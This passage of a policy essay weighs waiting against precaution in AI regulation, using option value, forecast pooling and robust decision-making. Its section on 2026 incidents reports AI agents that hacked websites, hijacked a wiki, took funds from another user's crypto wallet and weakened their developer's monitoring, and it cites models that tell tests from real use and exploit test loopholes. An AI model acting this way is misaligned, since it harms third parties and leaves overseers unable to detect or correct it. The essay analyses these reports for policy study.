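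Narayanan and Kapoor later gave lower priority to a category of "speculative" risks. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures, disputes that such risks can be separated from the rest. The boundary does move, as it did when OpenAI's agents weakened the company's own monitoring.

### Option value

The economics of waiting began in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when to build on a wild site that nobody could restore afterwards. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates their answer in a two-period model.

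Suppose developing the site will bring benefits of 100 in the second period, and leaving it wild will bring either 0 or 160, with equal probability. Someone who has to choose now compares 100 with an average of 80 and builds. Someone who can wait and find out will build if the wild site turns out to be worth 0 and preserve it if it turns out to be worth 160, for an average of 130. This is 30 more than the benefit of building now, and that gain is the option value of waiting. Building now makes sense only if it brings more than 30 in extra benefits during the first period.

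The option value is E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]), where D is the future benefit of developing, P is the future benefit of preserving, and E is the average over possible futures. It is never negative, because someone who learns the truth before choosing can still make the choice she would have made without it.

Fisher shows that this matches the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment, in which a firm holds off building a factory until it knows what its product will sell for. Option value can likewise support waiting to regulate, because companies that spend money to comply with a safety rule can't get all of it back if the rule turns out to be pointless. But Arrow, Fisher and Henry used it to argue for protecting the land, because building on it could not be undone. If releasing a powerful AI system is harder to undo than passing a law, the same reasoning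 supports delaying the release. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that benefits and policy costs can both be irreversible, and that waiting has this extra value only if there is also a chance to learn something.

Expecting to learn more about a danger doesn't always justify doing less about it now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied goods, such as fossil fuel, whose accumulated use may turn out to be harmful. Expecting better science gives people a reason to put off sacrifices until they know which ones are necessary. It also gives them a reason to cut back now, because they may later learn that the harm is severe and that they have already used too much.

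Which reason is stronger depends on how people feel about risk. In the simplest cases, better information justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence", or how strongly they want to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For a common family of utility functions, this means the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how much people dislike gambles, must be below one. Estimates of this coefficient range from 0.1 to 100.

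Gollier and colleagues then add irreversible damage, which strengthens the case for early prevention. In a simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of learning more cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when the harm was irreversible. With a coefficient of 2, the prospect of learning more could raise or lower that level. So economists can't tell a government to wait just because science is advancing.

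### A worked example

In an invented example of this trade-off, a rule costs 10 and fully prevents a harm of 1,000, if the harm is real. Waiting reveals whether it is real, but by then 10% of the harm has become unavoidable.

Regulating now costs the government 10 whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real and 110 if it is, made up of 100 in harm and 10 for adopting the rule afterward. If p is the probability that the danger is real, waiting costs 110p on average, which is less than 10 when p is below 10/110, or about 9.1%.

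If there were no chance to learn more, the choice would be to regulate now or never, and the rule would be worth having whenever p exceeded 1%. If p is 5%, regulating now costs 10, never regulating costs 50 on average, and waiting costs 5.5. Waiting is therefore the best choice over a range of probabilities at which never regulating would be a bad mistake.

Now suppose that if the harm turns out not to be real, the government repeals the rule and companies recover 80% of its cost. Acting now then costs 10 if the harm is real and 2 if it isn't, an average of 2 + 8p. Waiting is cheaper when 110p is less than 2 + 8p, so the cutoff falls to 2/102, or about 2%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the cutoff.

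| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if the probability of harm is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.1% |
| Waiting locks in 1% of the harm | 50% |
| Waiting locks in half of the harm | 2.0% |
| One time in five, nobody notices a real danger until all the harm is done | 3.5% |
| The rule prevents only half of the harm | 16.7% |
| Repeal recovers 80% of the rule's cost if there is no harm | 2.0% |

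The tournament's median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median expert put it at 12%. With the original cutoff of 9.1%, the superforecaster would wait and the expert would act. With the cutoff of 2%, both would act, though the superforecaster's estimate is only just above it. The example can't settle a real dispute, because its costs and harms are made up. It does show that making a rule easier to reverse can end a policy disagreement that years of argument about probabilities might not.

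Companies may not be able to recover all the costs of regulation. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability law. If the prospect of liability alone can discourage inventors, a later repeal won't bring back the years of lost work. Delaying a useful technology may also lead to deaths. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of regulation, compares the roughly 4,000 early deaths projected from the Chernobyl nuclear accident with an estimated 13,200 Americans who died in 2010 from respiratory illness caused by coal power.

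These examples make it plausible that early rules are costly and hard to undo when they stop people from inventing or selling things. The claim is much less plausible for paperwork requirements. A company can't recover the staff time it spent on a safety report, but it can stop writing reports as soon as the government stops requiring them. Governments can also back away from a rule before it takes effect, as the European Commission proposed for the AI Act's high-risk duties.

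### Collingridge's dilemma

In the worked example, the government learns the truth and can still prevent 90% of the harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that governments seldom have both the knowledge and the ability to act on it. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, so controlling it is slow and expensive. His summary, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", is quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

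Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants to wait, because the evidence improves over time but also becomes harder to act on. It is also a problem for early regulation, which may aim at the wrong target, as SB 1047's threshold did, according to Newsom. Collingridge did not recommend waiting. Genus and Stirling list his remedies in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, including keeping several technical options available, preferring decisions that people can correct later, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few huge ones.

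The historical record is more favorable to waiting than Collingridge was. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that control often does catch up, as it did with cars, which governments made cleaner after manufacturers had sold millions. This happened mostly where scientists already understood how the harm came about, even if the technology was new, as when a new engine emits familiar gases. These cases also count as successes only because the environment was resilient enough not to collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

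The article describes the harder cases as risks with newly discovered causes, risks that depend on how people and politicians respond, and technologies with broad and vaguely defined abilities. AI has all of these features to some degree. Governments managed the risks of nuclear power and civil aviation, which are also complex and hard to analyse, but engineers built several layers of protection into those systems, and technically competent organisations ran them. These industries are therefore examples of society coping with new dangers by taking heavy precautions.

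### Two models of learning about AI

Economists have built models of how fast society should adopt a technology like AI when nobody yet knows how dangerous it is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more powerful the technology has become.

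Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. If that probability starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, the probability falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one and to 3.3% after 40. A sector should switch when the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that disaster strikes soon multiplied by the chance of getting stuck and the value of all later damage. Less dangerous sectors therefore switch earlier.

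Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which half of the sectors couldn't switch back to the old technology and the damage in a sector would be one to five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves 1.8 points faster. The more promising technology should spread more slowly because a disaster would do more damage, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the very large benefits still to come. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

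Private companies bear only part of the damage from AI, so they adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen far enough. Both policies involve waiting, but companies wait to use AI while the government has to act at the start.

Their example still depends on a disputed forecast. The starting probability of 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and a lower figure would justify faster adoption. They acknowledge that the model's parameter values are hugely uncertain. They also assume that society learns at the same rate however much it uses AI. Michael Hanemann pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher's original argument had relied on the same assumption, which he called "independent learning".

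Gans instead assumes that harms come to light only when people use AI, and sooner the more they use it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years and, if harmful, does damage of 4 in each year of use. If people could not learn whether it was harmful, adopting it would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below 25%. But if they can find out from a year of full use and then stop, a harmful technology causes a net loss of 3 and a harmless one brings a benefit of 2, so trying it is worthwhile up to a probability of 40%.

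This supports the idea that governments should let AI spread and react to the problems, but it depends on being able to stop adoption. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that someone already optimistic about AI should slow down to learn, while a pessimist should try a little, provided the odds aren't too bad. He also recommends preparing for harm in advance, through measures such as investment in cybersecurity or licensed private regulators that could respond quickly.

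Which kind of learning applies to AI depends on the harm. Nobody could find out in a laboratory how chatbots affect a generation of schoolchildren, so Gans's assumption fits that case. Before a model's release, evaluators can test whether it can break into computer systems. That is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, except that somebody has to run the tests. In both economic models, the government learns from whether harm appears, so neither gives it a reason to wait until forecasters agree.

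### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) repeatedly did things nobody had authorised. These incidents are a small test of whether governments and the public learn of problems in time and whether the harm in the meantime is minor.

The best-known case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Gibson (2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). In early September, Reuters revealed that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In mid-September, OpenAI published six more incidents, the first under its new disclosure framework. A week later, Nolan (2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*) described attacks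 that outside researchers had found on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. The researchers thought some agents might still have been active in recent weeks.

By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reported that the company disclosed four more incidents in mid-October and rated two of them critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

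Waiting brought information far faster than it did for climate sensitivity, where scientists took four decades to narrow the range of estimates. But much of the information came from people who went looking for it. Reuters and the outside researchers found cases that OpenAI had not made public, and OpenAI's framework produced others. A government that had only waited would have depended on the company's own account and whatever reporters happened to find. The evidence also did little to bring the two camps together. Someone who expects a catastrophe can cite the agents that broke into systems without permission, while a sceptic can reply that nothing terrible followed.

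The harms recorded so far support waiting. In one of the October cases, an internal research model was testing a cryptocurrency app on 26 June when it couldn't get free tokens to pay the network's fees, so it used someone else's wallet. Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the tokens had little real-world value. Break-ins at government sites are more serious, and if an agent copies someone's medical records, nobody can take the copy back, but neither is close to a harm that a country couldn't recover from.

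The known cases are a minimum, however, and the delays in detecting and disclosing them matter more than the damage. In the worked example, a one-in-five chance of noticing a real danger too late lowered the cutoff from 9.1% to 3.5%, and in 2026 a leading developer for months missed or held back incidents that it considered critical. The public learned about the wallet about 16 weeks after the agent used it. METR estimates that the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles in slightly less time than that, every 3.6 months. A government that waits for incidents like this one before it acts will be responding to systems that developers have already replaced with more capable ones.

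## The argument for precaution

People who want governments to act early cite the same spread of forecasts as people who want them to wait. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Some well-informed people think an AI catastrophe has a non-trivial probability.
2. Experts disagree so widely that nobody can confidently dismiss those estimates.
3. The catastrophe would be irreversible.
4. Precautions would cost far less than the catastrophe.

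If all four are true, governments should take precautions now.

Tokson, a law professor, made much the same argument in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Tokson cited a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction or something equally bad. This appears to be the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording. Premise 1 doesn't need a majority, though. Even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

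Tokson also answered Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that AI extinction resembles no past event. Forecasters can separately estimate whether anyone will build AI that surpasses humans in general, whether its goals will conflict with ours, and whether humans would then die out. Each of these steps has precedents. Machines already beat people in many narrow fields, one AI system learned to delete its data because that was the fastest way to sort it, and humans have wiped out many less capable species. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate of the risk of extinction.

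Breaking a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities gives forecasters a starting point, but it won't make them agree. With three steps, a forecaster who gives each one 50% arrives at 12.5%, while one who gives each 10% arrives at 0.1%, so a fivefold disagreement about each step becomes a 125-fold disagreement about the result.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) restates the "evidence dilemma" that California's experts had borrowed from the first edition. The dilemma is whether to act on thin evidence or wait while society stays exposed to risk. It arises because AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect.

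The dilemma involves a drawback to acting early and a drawback to waiting, but it does not establish which is larger. It is therefore not an argument for precaution, though it is easily mistaken for one. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues also find that the evidence is much better for some risks than for others. Researchers have robust evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future abilities, such as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues think current systems lack the abilities this would require. Inside Privacy, a blog on technology law, highlights their remark that experts' views of its likelihood vary widely.

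Waiting may produce both better evidence and misleading evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A regulator who plans to act when a model fails a safety test might therefore wait too long, even if developers test everything.

Premise 3 is true of only some AI harms. Nobody can reverse an extinction, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. But governments can retrain or compensate workers who lose their jobs, so the argument gives little support to hurried rules about the labour market.

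### Whether disagreement is itself a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the disagreement is itself a bad sign. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't differ this much about how a machine works. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, but Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project, by contrast, would have agreed that thermonuclear war could cause a global catastrophe.

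A technology is usually safer while the science behind it is immature. Physicists who are still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, can't build a nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is an exception. Developers grow AI systems by training them, without understanding how they work inside, so the systems can become powerful while the science stays primitive. They compare this to physicists being able to grow ever larger bombs while still arguing about how the bombs worked.

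The Manhattan Project comparison is loose, since bombs are meant to destroy and nobody needed a theory to know that a war fought with them would be terrible. Early disagreement about a technology that people meant to be useful would be a better comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that disagreement doesn't prove their book's thesis. If the field is immature, Hinton's estimate of more than 50% is as poorly founded as LeCun's confidence.

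The argument for precaution counts against very low estimates of risk, because a forecaster needs to know a lot to be 99.9% sure in a field that nobody understands. Sceptics would answer that their low estimates rest on a starting assumption of slow change, not on a theory of AI. The two sides still have to settle what to believe by default when the science doesn't provide an answer.

### Pooling 0.1% and 20%

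How much the disagreement supports precaution depends on how one combines the forecasts. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics ended up putting the risk near 0.1% and the worried experts near 20%. The plain average of those two figures is about 10%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying 1/999 by 1/4 gives 1/3,996, whose square root is about 1/63. Odds of 1 to 63 mean a probability of about 1.6%.

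In the worked example of a rule that costs 10 and prevents a harm of 1,000, waiting was the better choice when the probability of harm was below 9.1%. Given the same two experts' forecasts, a government that averages them would regulate at once, while one that uses their geometric mean would wait.

| The two estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
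| 0.0001% and 20% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 2.13% and 12% (median superforecaster and expert, catastrophe by 2100) | 7.1% | 5.2% |

In the second row the sceptic becomes a thousand times more confident, but the average barely changes. The geometric mean is instead too sensitive to very low estimates, since one forecaster who says exactly zero brings the pooled estimate to zero, however many others disagree. The choice between the two hardly matters for the tournament medians, because those estimates are closer together.

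*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities. If one of the two experts is right and you have no idea which, there is a 50% chance that the true figure is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.1%, which averages to about 10%. The essay also shows that the geometric mean of the odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the estimate for one outcome depends on whether anybody asked about the other two.

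Defenders of the geometric mean of odds can point to a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, in which it was more accurate than the average at pooling about 1,300 people's answers to 69 geopolitical questions. It also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both experts agree that some discovery multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, which raises their estimates to 1% and 71%. The geometric mean is then 13.7%, whether one pools the estimates before or after revising them. The average is 36% if the experts revise their estimates first, and 53% if one averages the old estimates and then revises the result.

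Someone who averages can explain that difference. The discovery is also evidence that the worried expert was right, so that expert should now get about 74% of the weight, which makes the two calculations agree.

Averaging the forecasts seems the better rule for this decision. The two sides in 2023 had different views of what happens when machines overtake people, rather than slightly different readings of the same evidence, and a compromise between those views is less likely to be true than either one. Expected losses also rise in proportion to probability, so a government that wants to limit them does worse if it lets one very confident sceptic cancel out a serious warning. The geopolitical results are weak evidence against averaging, since none of those questions resembled extinction.

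The government could trust the sceptic more, but the average would fall below 1% only if the worried expert got less than 4.5% of the weight. The best argument for premise 2 is that even someone who doubts the worried expert has to be more than 95% sure that the sceptic is right before dismissing the danger.

However, disagreement doesn't make the danger larger. A government that weighs expected losses should respond in much the same way to two conflicting risk estimates that average 10% as to a 10% estimate that everyone accepts. The main difference is that disagreement may mean there is more to learn, which raises the option value of waiting.

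### Weak and strong versions of the principle

The precautionary principle comes mainly from environmental law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces the best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration. Under it, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

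This is a weak version, because it only rules out uncertainty alone as a reason for inaction, and the measure still has to be worth its cost. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak version a truism but a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll opposed any costly step on global warming until people were sure it was a problem. Anyone who argues that governments must not regulate AI until experts agree on the danger makes the same mistake.

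Under the strong precautionary principle, as Sachs (2011) defines it in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, regulators presume that they should regulate an activity that poses a serious threat, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat, and whoever wants to carry on the activity has to overcome that presumption. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes the weak version, in which uncertainty is no reason to refuse precautions, from the strong version, in which uncertainty is a reason to take them.

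The table adapts four versions of the precautionary principle from the law professor Richard Stewart and a disclosure version from Sunstein, with examples of what each might mean for AI.

| Version | What it asks for | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Don't reject regulation just because the harm is uncertain | Judge each proposal on its costs and benefits |
| Disclosure | Tell people about the risks you may be exposing them to | Publish the results of safety tests |
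| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Stop well short of abilities that evaluators consider dangerous |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless you can show there is no appreciable risk | Require the strongest known protection against misuse |
| Prohibition | Stop unless you can show there is no appreciable risk | Ban training until the developer proves the model safe |

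Anthropic's extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 resemble the best-available-technology version of precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added such safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

### The worst-case rule

Tokson goes beyond the weak version by appealing to maximin, the rule that one should choose the option with the best worst outcome. Maximin requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when forecasters can't agree on any. But it can lead to strange choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 depending on the scenario, and another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, one should choose the first, because 6 is more than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

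Gardiner (2004), a philosopher who applied the rule to climate change, would use it only under conditions taken from John Rawls. In a later version that the encyclopedia summarises, there are four:

- The decision-makers don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
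- Those outcomes are realistic.

If estimates of extinction risk are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, governments don't know the probabilities. This helps to establish the first condition and strengthens the case for maximin. Extinction plainly meets the third condition. People who expect a slow, manageable transition would dispute the fourth.

The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Gardiner thought climate policy might satisfy it because stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world production. AI could bring much larger gains. If a halt to AI development held growth at 2.5% a year, instead of the 3.5% that Karger and colleagues' median economist expected with rapid progress, the economy would be about 9% smaller after ten years. Patients would miss any treatments AI would have helped to find. Most people would care about losses of that size. A reporting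 requirement gives up almost nothing, so Gardiner's conditions suit such rules much better than bans.

Gardiner observes that critics of the precautionary principle are often really arguing that a case doesn't meet its conditions. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the attempt to find a single rule, drawing on the practices of navigators, who take many kinds of precautions that nobody can rank from weak to strong.

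Tokson doesn't address a more basic problem with applying maximin to AI regulation. The rule compares only the worst outcomes, not their probabilities. If a safety law lowers the probability of extinction from 5% to 1%, the worst outcome is still extinction, so maximin gives no reason to pass the law. Tokson thinks the rule favours regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, but it supports only measures that make the catastrophe impossible or less severe, and hardly any proposed AI law would do that.

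Buchak's alternative avoids this by giving extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the others. In one of Buchak's illustrations, a cautious person replaces the probability *p* of the better outcome with *p*². In the worked example, a government that had to regulate now or never would regulate if the probability of harm exceeded 1%. With Buchak's weighting, a 99.5% chance of avoiding harm counts as 99%, so the cutoff falls to about 0.5%. Halving the cutoff is a smaller effect than switching between the two pooling rules, which changed the estimated risk sixfold.

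Buchak argues that when a policy affects people whose attitude to risk is unknown, the government should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She had future generations and climate policy in mind, but people living alongside AI systems they didn't choose are in a similar position.

In the later article *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) separates two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is ambiguity-aversion, where people who can't assign a sharp probability act as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, where people give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. Buchak concludes that risk-avoidance is the better basis for the precautionary principle. If so, premise 2 matters less than its supporters think, because a risk-avoidant person would want precautions against a 5% risk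 of extinction whether or not forecasters agreed on that figure.

### Precaution has risks of its own

Sunstein's main objection is to the strong version of the precautionary principle. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. A law that slows AI down might delay a medicine or a defence against cyberattacks, so strong precaution, applied consistently, would forbid that law too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and overlook others. They notice losses more than gains they never received, and when a disaster is vivid enough they stop asking how likely it is.

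Sachs replies that the strong version of the precautionary principle requires whoever creates a risk to research and justify it, but doesn't aim to remove all risk. American drug approval already works like this, and regulators still consider trade-offs. Lawmakers could even require the company to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Sachs concedes that the principle shouldn't apply to every risk society faces.

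The drug example shows that shifting the burden of proof doesn't have to bring an industry to a halt, but it is less reassuring about AI. A drug company can run a trial of one product for one disease, while a general-purpose model has many uses, and Bengio and colleagues report that performance in tests doesn't reliably predict what happens outside them. A developer might never be able to prove such a model safe, so requiring that proof could amount to a ban. Requiring proof of something narrower, such as that a model gives no useful help to someone building a weapon, would be closer to drug approval.

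### Tiny probabilities and self-selected forecasters

A precautionary argument can also justify too much. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, and if future generations are counted, a far smaller chance can outweigh almost any drawback of a precaution. The philosopher Neil Manson noticed that the same reasoning also counts against the precaution, since it is always possible that the precaution will cause a catastrophe too.

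Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic excludes most invented disasters. AI extinction is harder to exclude because even the sceptics' estimates aren't tiny. The superforecasters' 0.38% equals about 30 million expected deaths. The objection has more force against particular measures. If somebody claims that a new licence would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected benefit is 8,000 lives, but no experiment or track record could distinguish that effect from zero or from a small increase in risk.

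Another objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that worried people are more likely to become forecasters of AI risk. Suppose 1,000 people read the same arguments, and ordinary differences in judgment scatter their estimates around 1%. If the 20 with the highest estimates become safety researchers, a survey of safety researchers will find high estimates that reflect no extra information about AI. Something like this may have happened in Field's survey and the 2023 collaboration, which both found most of their worried participants through a few closely connected networks.

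Self-selection can lower estimates too, because people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it, leaving less worried people in the companies. Even if self-selection explains why a group holds a view, the view may still be right. The sensible response is to give the worried group less weight rather than none. If its weight falls from a half to a fifth, the weighted average of the two groups' estimates, 0.1% and 20%, falls from 10% to about 4%, which is still far from negligible.

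### From the argument to a measure

Precaution is easiest to defend when the harm would be permanent and the measure is cheap and produces evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, calls for more transparency and "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from the leading developers. Researchers would use the data, so their support isn't surprising, but it shows that people can agree on a measure without agreeing on the size of the risk.

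Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The evidence on loss of control is probably near the middle of that scale, though people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about where the evidence falls.

The four premises can't settle how far precaution should go, because that depends on how much a given measure would reduce the danger, which none of them covers. Tokson used them to support SB 1047, calling it a small step in the right direction. Yudkowsky and Soares start from similar premises, and in their comparison with bombs they say that engineers probably shouldn't be allowed to keep growing bigger ones.

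Suppose the pooled risk is 10% and the harm is 1,000, so the expected loss is 100. A reporting rule that costs 1 and removes a twentieth of the risk reduces the expected loss by 5. A halt that costs 60 reduces it by 50 if it removes half the risk, and by 90 if it removes nine tenths. The halt is a mistake in the first case and by far the better policy in the second. How much risk it removes depends on matters such as whether other countries would join it. Gardiner had the same difficulty after arguing for precaution on climate change. Gardiner recommended energy savings that pay for themselves and cheap cuts in emissions, but admitted that it was difficult to say how far beyond those a government should go.

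## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

The arguments for waiting and for precaution both depend on a probability of catastrophe, and forecasters don't agree on one. Pooling their estimates doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on the pooling rule. Water agencies and climate planners have had similar trouble for decades, and some of them now compare policies without first agreeing on probabilities.

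The best-known method for choosing a policy without agreed probabilities is robust decision-making, which researchers developed at RAND. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, then look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. The method is meant for "deep uncertainty", which *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines as a situation where the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. The dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo shows that AI regulation fits both parts of this definition.

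Researchers who study deep uncertainty founded a professional society in December 2015. RAND uses robust decision-making in water planning, energy and coastal resilience, among other areas, according to its *Expert Insights*. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) discusses the field's role in the IPCC's climate assessments.

Not every forecast is deeply uncertain. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) summarises a scale with uncertainty that statistics can describe at the top. Further down, people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities, and at the bottom they don't know what they don't know. Forecasts of American growth up to 2030, on which economists and superforecasters nearly agree, belong near the top of this scale, and forecasts of extinction much lower. When risks are well understood,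 the developers of robust decision-making recommend ordinary analysis, which looks for the best policy given the probabilities.

### Agreeing on decisions instead of assumptions

Ordinary policy analysis requires people to agree on assumptions. Experts produce a best estimate of the future, and analysts recommend the policy that suits it. Lempert and colleagues warn that if people dispute the estimate, they may argue about projections and never get to the policy, or choose a policy that fails when the future turns out differently. An opponent can also block a sound policy by casting doubt on the forecast behind it, as fossil-fuel companies tried to do with climate policy.

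Robust decision-making asks people to agree on a decision and lets them keep their own views about what is likely. It has five steps:

1. Frame the choice. The people involved set out their goals, the policies on offer and what they are unsure about, and analysts build or borrow a model that connects these.
2. Run each policy through many futures. Each future is one combination of assumptions, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
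3. Find where each policy fails. Software searches the results for the few conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. Compare the trade-offs. A policy that fails less often may cost more or be harder to carry out.
5. Revise. People suggest changes that would prevent the failures, and analysts test the new versions in the same way.

The model only has to calculate what would follow from a given set of assumptions, not predict what will happen. Two people with opposite expectations can therefore use the same model, provided they both accept how it connects causes to effects.

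The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, went through these steps with RAND in 2007. Two years earlier it had written a long-range plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures, and in nearly 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. The analysts varied six factors, but only a combination of three caused the high costs: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rain soaking into the region's aquifers, and unexpectedly severe effects of climate change on imported water.

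The agency could therefore ask what to do about that combination without deciding how likely it was. Reviewing the plan every five years, and correcting it if supply fell too far behind demand, cut the number of high-cost futures to about 30. Recycling more water and storing more in wet years cut it to 25, and the agency chose that version. According to Lempert and colleagues, even ratepayers who doubted climate change came to support it. They are describing their own project, but the sceptics had a reason to agree, since little of what the revised plan added would be wasted in a stable climate.

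### From war games to carbon taxes

Robust decision-making grew out of an argument at RAND about military simulations. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British task force needed weeks to get there, and everyone knew which forces each side had. RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the people who ran them to predict the war. They declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The skeptics asked what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

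In a study from 2000, which Mogensen and Thorstad use as their main example, RAND researchers Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They chose 1,611 futures that all matched economic history from 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

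They judged each policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. A carbon tax alone was best if climate damage was small and businesses took up new technology readily. In other futures, combining the tax with a subsidy was better. The combination had little regret even in the futures that favoured the tax alone, while the tax alone had a lot of regret in the others. Someone unsure which future to expect therefore had a good reason to choose the combination. Finally, the researchers used a computer to search the inputs they had neglected for a future that would overturn this result. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

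### Two larger applications

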